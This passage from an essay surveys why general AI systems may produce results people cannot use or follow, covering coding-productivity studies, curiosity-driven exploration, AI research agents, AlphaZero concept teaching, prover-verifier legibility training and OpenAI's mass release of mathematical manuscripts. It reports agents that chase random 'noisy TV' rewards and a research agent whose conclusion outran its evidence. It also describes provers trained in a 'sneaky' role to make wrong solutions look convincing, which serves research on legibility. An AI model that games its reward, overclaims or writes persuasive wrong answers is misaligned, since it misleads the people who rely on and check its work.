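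The consultancy McKinsey surveyed a broader group of 1,719 people about their work and their organisations for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Eighty per cent said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had contributed at all to their organisation's operating profit. That share was about the same as a year earlier, although the share of large companies scaling up AI agents had risen from 27% to 40%. These answers are people's own impressions, which can be too favourable. Earlier studies of code completion cited by He and colleagues measured modest effects or none, although developers thought it helped.

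### Lack of focus or slow review

If AI tools were mostly working on the wrong problems, reviewers would probably reject more AI-written changes or send them back more often, and developers would undo more of them later. He and colleagues found little sign of this. After adjusting for the author, month and size of each change, they found that reviewers merged AI-written pull requests about as often as others and asked for no more rounds of revision. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes didn't rise either.

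The company did run short of reviewers, because its pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. The company coped largely by letting software do more of the checking. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The lighter review also weakens the evidence about focus, because reviewers who look less closely will miss more changes that solve the wrong problem.

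Autocomplete suggests the next bit of code while a developer types, and the developer decides what to build and whether to accept each suggestion. Demirer and colleagues found that its gains also shrank between writing code and releasing it, with 228% more lines of code, 36% more commits and 10% more releases. Because the developer chooses the task, the shrinking gains can't be the result of the tool picking the wrong one.

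Poor direction may still account for some of the shortfall. At He and colleagues' company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Older code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down, and agents do worse without that context. But the newer collections also used more modern technology, which may explain the difference instead. The gain also grew from about 12% when a developer first used AI to roughly double after nine months. Developers may have been learning to state tasks clearly, but the models improved over the same period, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects.

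How an organisation works may affect how much it benefits from AI. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, nearly three quarters of the respondents who reported the largest benefits said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned how they work because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. This is only a correlation, the group reporting the largest benefits included 92 respondents, and McKinsey sells advice on such redesigns. But the finding is consistent with the evidence from programming, where the gains shrank at the stages that still relied on people.

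Cost could also explain part of the flat profits. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending per developer on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. In McKinsey's survey, one respondent in five said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

Slow review and unchanged ways of working therefore explain the gap between code and releases better than lack of focus does, but they don't explain what happened after release. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025 across four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four, and a larger share of the apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find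 them, and the data aren't enough to tell which. More reviewers or a model that followed every instruction perfectly wouldn't have helped a developer whose app nobody wanted.

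## Correct results that nobody has a use for

An app can work perfectly and have no users, and a theorem can be true without being worth reading. A very short program can print 1 + 0 = 1, then 2 + 0 = 2, and so on forever, and every line is a theorem of arithmetic. At a billion lines a second, it would produce about 3 × 10¹⁶ theorems a year, but anyone who knows that n + 0 = n for every number n would learn nothing from them.

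Nobody would ask a general system for this list. The risk arises when a system chooses its own problems, as it might if its makers pursued generality for its own sake. There are infinitely many truths, and the system would need a way to decide which to look for.

### Wolfram on what people care about

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created the software Mathematica, thinks that most of what computers could do has no connection with human interests. In *How to Think Computationally about AI, the Universe and Everything* (2023), he calls the combined result of all possible computations the "ruliad". AIs could explore it on their own, but he expects most of what they did would seem "random and pointless" to people, much as most of nature seems to have no purpose.

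He illustrates this with an image generator trained on pictures people made. The description "a cat in a party hat" picks out one place among all the images the generator can produce. Images close to that place still show cats, but a little further away they mostly show things that people have no words for.

Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) gives examples from science. There are 159 possible alkanes (simple hydrocarbons) with 11 carbon atoms, and at least 42 seem to be missing from every registry of chemicals. Chemists could work out the properties of the missing ones, but apparently nobody has had a reason to. Similarly, two steps of deduction from some typical axioms of logic produce a vast number of theorems, but textbooks name only two of them.

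Wolfram found that if a computer lists the theorems of logic from the simplest upwards, most of them follow from earlier ones. The few that don't are almost exactly the ones that have names. A machine could therefore pick out the textbook theorems without any information about logicians. No line in the list of sums would pass the same test, since they all follow from one general rule.

Even so, he concludes that there is no abstract notion of interestingness that an AI could discover "ahead of our choices". His own example counts against this a little, because it shows that an abstract rule can remove repetition within a subject, at least in basic logic. But the rule can't explain why people study logic and ignore countless other sets of axioms, so he seems right about the choice of subject.

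Wolfram's own discoveries depended on such choices. The smallest universal Turing machine known since the early 1960s had 7 states and 4 colours. He used a computer to search smaller machines systematically, and it found one with 2 states and 3 colours, which was proved universal in 2007. Wolfram himself had decided that the smallest machine was worth finding. In Edge's *Mining the Computational Universe*, he says that anyone who searches for useful programs must first define what they want. In a livestream in May 2026, he said that it is still easy to produce any number of interesting-looking results, and that the bottleneck is connecting them to the rest of science.

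A result that has no use now may find one later. Factoring very large numbers had almost no practical importance for centuries, until cryptographers in the 1970s based a widely used method of encryption on its difficulty. Wolfram similarly argues in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that surprises can bring even very obscure knowledge into focus. Although this is a good reason to let people follow their curiosity, it only weakly supports generating truths indiscriminately, because somebody would still have to find the valuable one among the rest.

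### Curiosity and the noisy TV

One way to make an agent explore without a goal set by humans is to reward it for novelty. The agent predicts what it will observe next and receives a bonus when it is wrong, on the theory that a wrong prediction marks something it hasn't learned yet. In a maze, this can lead it into new rooms.

The theory fails when something is random. Suppose an agent gets a bonus of 1 the first time it visits a room, and half the previous bonus on each later visit. However often the agent returns, its total from the room stays below 2. If the room has a television that shows random pictures, the agent might get 0.5 every time it looks at the screen, because it never gets better at predicting the next picture. After four looks, its total from the television is 2, which is already more than it could get from visiting the room, and the total grows with every further look.

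In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda and colleagues (2018) tested this by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both versions of the curiosity bonus they tried, although given enough time the agents sometimes learned to reach the maze's reward consistently. They also pointed out that anything too complicated for the agent to learn, or only partly visible to it, can have the same effect, even if it isn't truly random.

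Researchers have since tried many remedies. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that an agent that counts its visits to each state reliably avoids the television in small grid worlds, but that counting isn't feasible when there are too many states. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) describes a harder test, a maze in which the agent carries the television and can watch at any time. A method that was supposed to have solved the problem still gave its largest bonuses for watching. A version with a memory of earlier surprises was less distracted and scored 0.9, compared with 0.85 for an agent with no curiosity bonus. No other curiosity method in the test beat the agent without a bonus. The maze was designed to fool such methods, so they may do better elsewhere, but the result shows how easily an agent rewarded for novelty can end up seeking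 noise.

### Lenat's AM

A program that explores mathematics needs some way to choose what to look at. Douglas Lenat's AM, which he described in his 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford, began with about a hundred basic concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 rules of thumb. AM used the rules to propose new concepts and to score each possible task by how interesting it was likely to be. It always worked on the task with the highest score.

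One rule was to look at extreme cases. When AM applied it to the number of divisors a number has, it arrived at the primes, which have exactly two. Without proving anything, AM also generated the conjectures that every number has a unique set of prime factors and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture, already famous).

After this, AM produced little of interest. Lenat thought that rules suited to sets worked badly on the new concepts AM had found. He and John Seely Brown later concluded that AM owed much of its success to the programming language Lisp, in which a small change to a short program often produces another meaningful piece of mathematics. People had therefore supplied AM's standard for what was interesting, partly through Lenat's rules and partly through a language that mathematicians had helped to shape.

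Lenat next built EURISKO, which could change its own rules. From 1984 he worked on Cyc, a huge collection of everyday knowledge that people entered by hand. Language models now learn much of that knowledge from text, and perhaps also some of people's sense of what is interesting.

### Compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had proposed rewarding prediction errors in the first place, suggested a remedy for random distractions in 1991. The agent should receive a reward when its errors shrink over time, so a television that never becomes more predictable pays nothing. He later expressed the idea in terms of compression:

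interest = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

Here "bits" means the length of the shortest description of some data that the observer can find. Evolving Thoughts' *Of Interest* (2023) quotes a summary of the theory in which interestingness is the "first derivative" of beauty. On this theory, something is beautiful if the observer can describe it briefly, and interesting while the description is getting shorter.

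Suppose an observer studies three strings of 1,000 binary digits. The first is random and takes 1,000 bits to describe both before and after study, so its interest is 0. The second alternates between 0 and 1. The observer already knows this pattern and can describe the string in 20 bits, so its interest is also 0. The third looks random at first, but the observer finds a rule that shortens its description from 1,000 bits to 300, so its interest is 700.

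The formula deals with the television and the endless list of sums. But a system could also make steady progress at predicting how pebbles lie on a particular beach. The formula would count every bit the system saved, even if nobody wanted to know about the pebbles, because compression progress only measures whether there is something to learn.

### OMNI

*OMNI* (2023) tries to fill this gap with a language model. People write about what they find interesting or dull, so a model trained on their writing may have absorbed their standards. OMNI trains an agent in a simulated world on tasks that the agent is making progress on and that the language model judges interesting given what the agent can already do. Agents trained this way did better than agents whose tasks were chosen at random or by learning progress alone. The second comparison suggests that the language model was removing tasks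 that were learnable but pointless, such as slight variations on old ones.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the idea to a system that invents its own tasks and writes the code for them. The system compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive, and a language model then judges whether the new one is novel, surprising or worthwhile. This check is separate partly because a model can't read the whole archive while inventing a task, and partly because judging a solution is often easier than producing one.

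Both systems are evidence that a language model can recognise repetition in games and simulations, but not that it can recognise a good scientific question. Wolfram doubts that a model can recognise a really new one, because a network trained on existing literature will favour "more of the same", much as he thinks peer reviewers do.

Krenn and Champion (2026, *Daedalus*) want to define creativity and novelty as computable objectives that don't take humans as the standard. This might help a system value something the literature has missed, but it would also remove the protection that OMNI gets from human writing. The noisy TV problem is an example of what can happen when a system maximises a formula for novelty.

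### Agents with somebody else's research question

A system can also start from a question that somebody already cares about. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables differ from its training data.

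An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use, separate credits for processors and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission. They had spent months on the same question, so they could judge the work in detail, and the agent couldn't have found their answers online.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They searched the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6.

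Their reasons were mostly about judgement:

- The agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and the choices seemed unprincipled.
- The conclusions went further than the evidence. After a few failed attempts, the agent working on tables claimed that no useful signal could be found inside the model. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap".
- The papers added little to earlier work.
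- The writing was so dense and hedged that the reviewers struggled to tell what mattered.

One headline conclusion was unsupported, so these are not simply correct results that nobody wanted. But the work did become less interesting over time, according to the logs. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after about 5. The other agent gave up six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days supporting a negative result. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The requirement to produce a paper may have encouraged this, because the agents couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing.

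Neither dishonesty nor a lack of money was the cause. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers more attractive, and the agents dropped claims that failed. Each agent also left more than half of its model budget unspent.

The agents could also send drafts to a separate copy of the model for review. This reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the criticisms that the human reviewers made later. For example, it described the traits in the personas paper as "the friendliest possible case". The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This suggests that the model could identify what researchers value fairly well but used that ability badly, as if OMNI's judge had worked and the agent had ignored it. Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything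 would have had the same record.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is imminent. When they repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent again made no original contribution, though it did find a better dataset. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. The work predates GPT-6 Astra, and a stronger model might do better. The findings are still good evidence that an agent given a worthwhile question won't always produce a useful answer.

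### People as the source of questions

Defenders of general systems can reply that people will still choose the questions, and recent work in mathematics supports this. According to Kakaes in *Transformation*, a newsletter on mathematics and AI, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that 10,000 agents, directed by its mathematicians, had found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If the proof holds, it settles a problem that has carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* lists claims from the summer of 2026 that two other conjectures, one of them 153 years old, are false. People had posed all these problems long before AI systems worked on them, so nobody had to ask why the answers mattered.

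A conjecture also specifies what would count as an answer. The questions in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment did not, so the agents had to decide which data would be convincing and when a failed idea was worth trying again. A long project contains hundreds of such choices, and the person who asked the question doesn't make most of them. Human direction therefore protects better against pointless results when the goal is exact than when the agent has to work out what a good answer would look like.

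Kucharski, in *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, argues that proving something is never enough, because people have to choose what they want to know and what to do with it. A participant in the FrontierMath project similarly told Scientific American that people will remain indispensable for deciding "what is interesting and why", but was happy to leave the proving to machines and wanted only to know the answers. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, thinks that wanting only the answers misses the purpose of mathematics. He regards human understanding as the product of the work, and theorems and proofs as its residue, so a correct answer that nobody can follow would be of little value to him.

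The complaint about useless results is therefore weak when a system works on precise requests, and much stronger when its makers let it explore by itself. Training on human writing probably helps in both cases, but the experiments with research questions suggest that a model can identify dull work and still produce it.

### What a maximally intelligent system would be good for

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter from 2025, asks whether a system with the greatest possible ability in every respect would solve humanity's major problems. Like Chilson and Schwitzgebel, it doubts that intelligence fits on one scale. It adds that the usefulness of an ability depends on a creature's situation. A caterpillar would gain little from a chimpanzee's abilities, and extra ability can even be a burden if it takes more energy or brings in more information to sort through.

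According to the chapter, a maximal system might eventually solve any problem that has a solution, but it would probably need so much computing power and time that an answer to climate change could arrive too late. To be useful on a human timescale, a system would have to separate relevant information from irrelevant, as all known intelligent creatures do.

This is a fair description of an agent like AIXI, which weighs every possible future before it acts. It's less convincing as a description of general intelligence. If intelligence includes telling relevant information from irrelevant, a system with every ability at its maximum should be extremely good at that and wouldn't have to examine everything. Its makers would still have to specify what the information should be relevant to, so they would still have to choose which problems count.

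The chapter also identifies a difficulty with the more limited system it favors. People would have to restrict it to human concerns, which might remove its ability to find solutions nobody had thought of. OMNI has a similar trade-off, because a filter strict enough to exclude everything pointless will probably exclude some things that are merely unfamiliar.

The chapter's best argument is that climate change and poverty persist partly because solving them requires huge numbers of people and institutions to act against their short-term interests. A solution has to be morally acceptable to all of them, and somebody has to carry it out in time. According to the chapter, an AI might find a solution that is cheap and easy to carry out, but there is a significant chance that it won't. The argument applies less to problems that are mainly technical, such as finding a drug for a disease. Climate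 change is partly technical. Even a perfect treaty is useless if governments won't sign it, but much cheaper clean power would require far less agreement.

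## Results that humans cannot follow

Before signing a climate treaty drafted by an AI system, governments would want to know why it should work, but they might be unable to follow the explanation. The argument could be too long, since nobody can read a billion lines of proof, even if each line is easy to understand. It could depend on a concept that people lack, and then they might not understand it even if it were only half a page long. Or the explanation could be unclear because the developers trained the system to give correct answers and never rewarded clear explanations.

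These problems have different remedies. A computer can check an argument that is too long to read, a teacher can sometimes supply a missing concept, and a developer can change what training rewards. But a computer's check only gives people confidence that a result is correct, and they may still not understand why.

### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that if some maps needed a fifth colour, the smallest such map would contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, a computer then confirmed that any map containing it could be reduced to a smaller map that also needed five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs a fifth colour.

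The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. They had expected proofs to be surveyable, meaning that a person could go through the whole argument, but nobody could check the computer's part by hand. Believing the theorem therefore meant trusting an experiment with a machine. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon so completely that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof, and asked how relying on a computer was different.

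One difference is that other people can inspect the program, run it again or write their own. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the whole proof and verified it with a proof assistant, a program that checks logical steps. The philosopher Paul Teller had already replied to Tymoczko that surveying a proof is only a way to check whether it is correct, so a new way of checking doesn't change what a proof is. Teller seems right, and a well-tested checking program is probably more reliable than a tired referee.

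In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston suggests that the people who disliked the computer proof mostly didn't doubt the theorem, but wanted to understand why it was true. He compares them with beginners who print out the first 10,000 primes and then realise that a list of answers isn't what they wanted. There are also many ways to understand the same idea. A derivative, for example, can be understood as the slope of a curve, a speed or the best straight-line approximation to a function. A student who knows only the formal definition can check a calculation but may not see where else the idea applies.

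Thurston was partly defending himself, which *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) says people often forget. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example, because he had announced a major result without ever publishing the full proof. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they praise his account of understanding but complain that it draws attention away from the need to advertise results honestly and put a proof in the written record. Their complaint is fair, since an idea can feel illuminating and be wrong. Mathematicians need both a check that a result is true and an explanation of why, and a computer can supply the check without the explanation.

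### Yampolskiy's two limits

People might be unable to understand some results, however well anyone explained them. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that advanced AI systems could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations the systems could give. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which restates the argument, defines unexplainability as the impossibility of an explanation that is both "100% accurate and comprehensible".

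A completely accurate explanation of a decision would have to include everything that affected it, which for a language model means every weight it used. DeepSeek-V4 uses 49 billion weights for each token, and a person reading one weight a second would need about 1,550 years to read them all.

But no explanation meets this standard. An explanation of why a kettle boils doesn't need to mention each molecule. A more useful test is whether the explanation correctly predicts what would have happened in other circumstances. If a bank's system refused a loan because of missed payments, it should approve the same application without them, and the bank can check this by running the system again. People also don't always need to know how a system reached its answer. A proof can be short and clear even if the search that found it was enormous.

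*On Controllability of AI* uses the pigeonhole principle to argue that human understanding has a limit. If five letters go into four boxes, at least two must share a box. Similarly, a two-bit memory has only four possible states, so at least two of any five explanations must leave it in the same state, and nothing in the memory distinguishes them. A brain has vastly more states, but still a finite number, while there are infinitely many possible explanations.

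This shows that some explanations are too much for any one person. But it applies equally to an AI system with finite memory, and it doesn't identify which explanations those are. People also write things down and divide up the work. Probably nobody knows every part of an airliner in detail, but for each part there is somebody who does.

The paper also proposes measuring an algorithm by the minimum intelligence needed to design or understand it. Designing something can take far more intelligence than understanding it. Ordinary students learn calculus in a year or two, although it took exceptional mathematicians to invent it. If the gap is often that wide, a system well above human level could produce a great deal that people could learn. Yampolskiy's conclusion that *some* results will be incomprehensible is almost certainly true, but it doesn't establish whether such results will be common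 or include the ones people need.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess offers a way to test this, because programs have played better than any human for decades. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that strong players didn't already have, then tried to teach those ideas to four of the world's best players.

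The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, the numbers it calculates while assessing a position. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so for each position they compared the continuation it preferred with ones it had rejected and looked for the simplest direction that consistently separated the two. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, to find concepts it had learned near the end of its training.

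Many of the candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first used example positions to try to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, then tested that version on new positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Next, they compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games and dropped any concept that the human positions could account for about as well as AlphaZero's could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving less than 2% of the original candidates.

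The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report percentages without naming the players, and these imply the following counts:

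| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| **Total** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 52 (46%)** |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's new position weakened the opponent's king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The grandmaster called the idea "clever". On puzzles for that concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out of four.

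The improvement is encouraging, but the study had only four players, and the fourth solved just one more puzzle than before. All of them saw AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no comparison group to show how much they would have improved just by getting used to such puzzles. The later puzzles may also have been easier. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

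The teaching failed completely for one concept, which involved giving up material for space. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle missed AlphaZero's move in a later one. Schut and colleagues suggest that this concept may need more examples, and that people give more weight than AlphaZero does to material and king safety.

The study's first filter kept only concepts that another network could learn, so the study could not have found a concept that nobody can be taught. Some of AlphaZero's strength also comes from calculating far more continuations than a person can, which teaching cannot transfer. Still, the experiment is evidence against the assumption that everything a superhuman system has learned is beyond people.

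### Rewarding answers that people can check

A system's solutions can also be hard to follow when the subject is easy. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

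In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), 75 paid judges had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a more heavily trained model as on solutions from a less heavily trained one.

To counter this, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A much larger model, the prover, wrote solutions and was rewarded when they convinced the verifier. In its helpful role the solutions had to be correct, and in its sneaky role they had to be incorrect. The sneaky solutions were then added to the verifier's training data, so the same trick was less likely to work in the next round.

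After several rounds, the judges could assess the helpful solutions about as well as those from before the training, but the model kept about half of the accuracy gain that training for correctness alone had produced. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put it at 20 percentage points, with 60% accuracy compared with 80%.

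Kim and Lee suspected that the loss of accuracy was avoidable, since one model had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. They trained one model to solve problems, then a second, the translator, to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier without changing the answers. The translator lost reward whenever it made a wrong answer look convincing. On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone got 57.0% right and the translated solutions got 56.9%, while Kim and Lee's version of the original method got 22.3%.

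The tax had almost vanished, at least for small models and school mathematics. But Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also acknowledge that their version of the older method may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. Both experiments relied on problems with known answers, which developers won't have for an open question. The judges in the earlier experiment only had to spot errors, which requires much less than what Thurston meant by understanding.

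None of these failures required a general system. Appel and Haken's program did one job, AlphaZero played board games, and the answers from Kirchner and colleagues' model became unreadable as it trained on arithmetic. A general system could make the problem worse, because if a result combines knot theory with protein chemistry, few readers will know both subjects. A team could divide up the checking, but perhaps nobody in it would understand the whole result.

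### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. Most were written by a model it had not released. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If checking each manuscript took a month, one specialist would need about 60 years to check them all.

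OpenAI reduced that burden by supplying many of the proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. Once the statement and proof are written in a formal language, Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that about 300 results have Lean proofs. An OpenAI representative said the company had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that within a day OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

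Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its readers think it means. Suppose someone formalised Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defined "prime" as "odd". Lean would accept a very short proof, because every even number above 2 is the sum of two odd numbers. Mathematicians still have to examine the definitions and assumptions and judge whether the result matters.

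They also have to make sense of the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems in the collection and tried to read the solution. The colleague said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". This is one anecdote, but Tom's Hardware reports that other researchers found previously proved results and nonsensical explanations.

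Others were impressed. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had not been able to rule them out. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour in mathematics for people under 40, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. His praise doesn't contradict the complaints, since a very badly written paper can still contain a great result.

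The Riemann paper also suggests that the difficulty isn't always a missing concept. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that a person had edited it to make it easier to read, which would have been hard if people couldn't understand its ideas. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that for a smaller release in August, OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs and took responsibility for their correctness, although the model had produced the arguments. The October release was too large to get that kind of attention before OpenAI published it.

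Some mathematicians object to this approach altogether. Before the release, more than two dozen Fields Medal winners had signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. After it, the Association for Human Mathematics called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, shared the association's statement. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who is in a dispute with OpenAI over its Navier–Stokes proof, told Business Insider that the release seemed to have wiped out many early-career mathematicians' research programmes.

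Thurston described something similar. In the 1970s he proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians began to leave the field, although many interesting questions remained. His papers contained the results but not enough of the thinking behind them. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into passing on his way of thinking. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) quotes his view that mathematics exists only in a living community that "spreads understanding".

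OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on its major results, and to provide better explanations in future. If these work, mathematicians will get methods they can use on other problems along with the answers, though this will take much longer than three hours per result.

### When people can do without an explanation

Kirchner and colleagues write that when the stakes are high, correctness matters more than understanding. That is a sensible priority if people can establish correctness without understanding the result. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane worked out how it relieves pain only in 1971. If 450 of 1,000 patients recover on a new drug and 300 of 1,000 similar patients recover on a placebo, a doctor has good reason to prescribe the drug even if no chemist can explain how an AI system arrived at it. A farmer can rely on an unexplained weather forecast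 if it has rained on about 70% of the days when the system gave a 70% chance of rain.

The trial is a poor guide to patients who differ from the people in it, and the forecaster's record may mean little once the climate has changed. An explanation becomes more useful as the conditions of use differ more from those of the test. For example, someone who knows why a drug works has a better chance of predicting which other medicines will make it dangerous.

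Some claims have no such test. An AI system might advise a country to accept slower growth for a century in exchange for a lower risk of disaster. The country couldn't try both options, and it would see the results too late to choose differently. Its people could examine only the argument in advance. If they couldn't follow it, they would have to rely on the system's record in other matters, as in "Simon says", but with no program that anyone could rerun to settle the question.

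The advice also depends on how much growth a given reduction in risk is worth. People could check a system's predictions of their choices against their votes. But if the system recommended an aim they didn't share, its accurate predictions would be no reason to adopt it, and they would need reasons they could weigh for themselves. Hibbard, whom *On Controllability of AI* quotes, warns that if people can't understand the thoughts of AI systems, they won't be able to sort out the effects of any conflict between the systems' interests and their own.

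## How the goal of AGI affects the choice of research problems

Some critics argue that AGI is a bad goal for AI research because it draws effort away from problems that matter more. In their view, researchers can't directly measure progress towards an undefined goal, so they rely on benchmark scores. Money and prestige then go to the people who raise the scores. A problem that doesn't look like a step towards AGI, such as building a better communication aid for people who can't speak, loses support even though a solution would help many of them.

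Blili-Hamelin and colleagues develop this argument in their 2025 position paper, which describes six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They claim that talk of AGI makes all six worse, but not that it created them. The harm AGI does as a goal therefore depends on how much of each problem would remain if companies stopped using the word.

### Benchmarks that claim to measure everything

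Shared tests began as measures of performance on specific tasks, not of general ability. In the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation adopted a common format in which competitors train on the same public data and a referee scores the results. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) explain in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that this format rewarded performance over attractive theories. It also sped up the work, because researchers who used to update their results twice a year could now check an experiment every hour. Because the tasks were narrow, anyone could ask whether a test resembled the work the system was meant to do.

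Later benchmarks were more ambitious. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs introduced in 2009, had 20 times as many categories as popular earlier collections. Fei-Fei Li, one of its creators, described it as an attempt to map "the entire world of objects" and called object recognition the "north star" of computer vision. GLUE, a set of tests on English text, stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation. Raji and colleagues compare such benchmarks to the museum in a Sesame Street book, which is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. The museum's rooms are for arbitrary categories, such as carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

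Their concern is construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people say it measures. Suppose an eighth of the questions in a test about photographs are on dog breeds. A system that improves by 40 points on those questions and not at all on the rest will gain 5 points overall, and people who see only the total may conclude that machines have come closer to understanding images.

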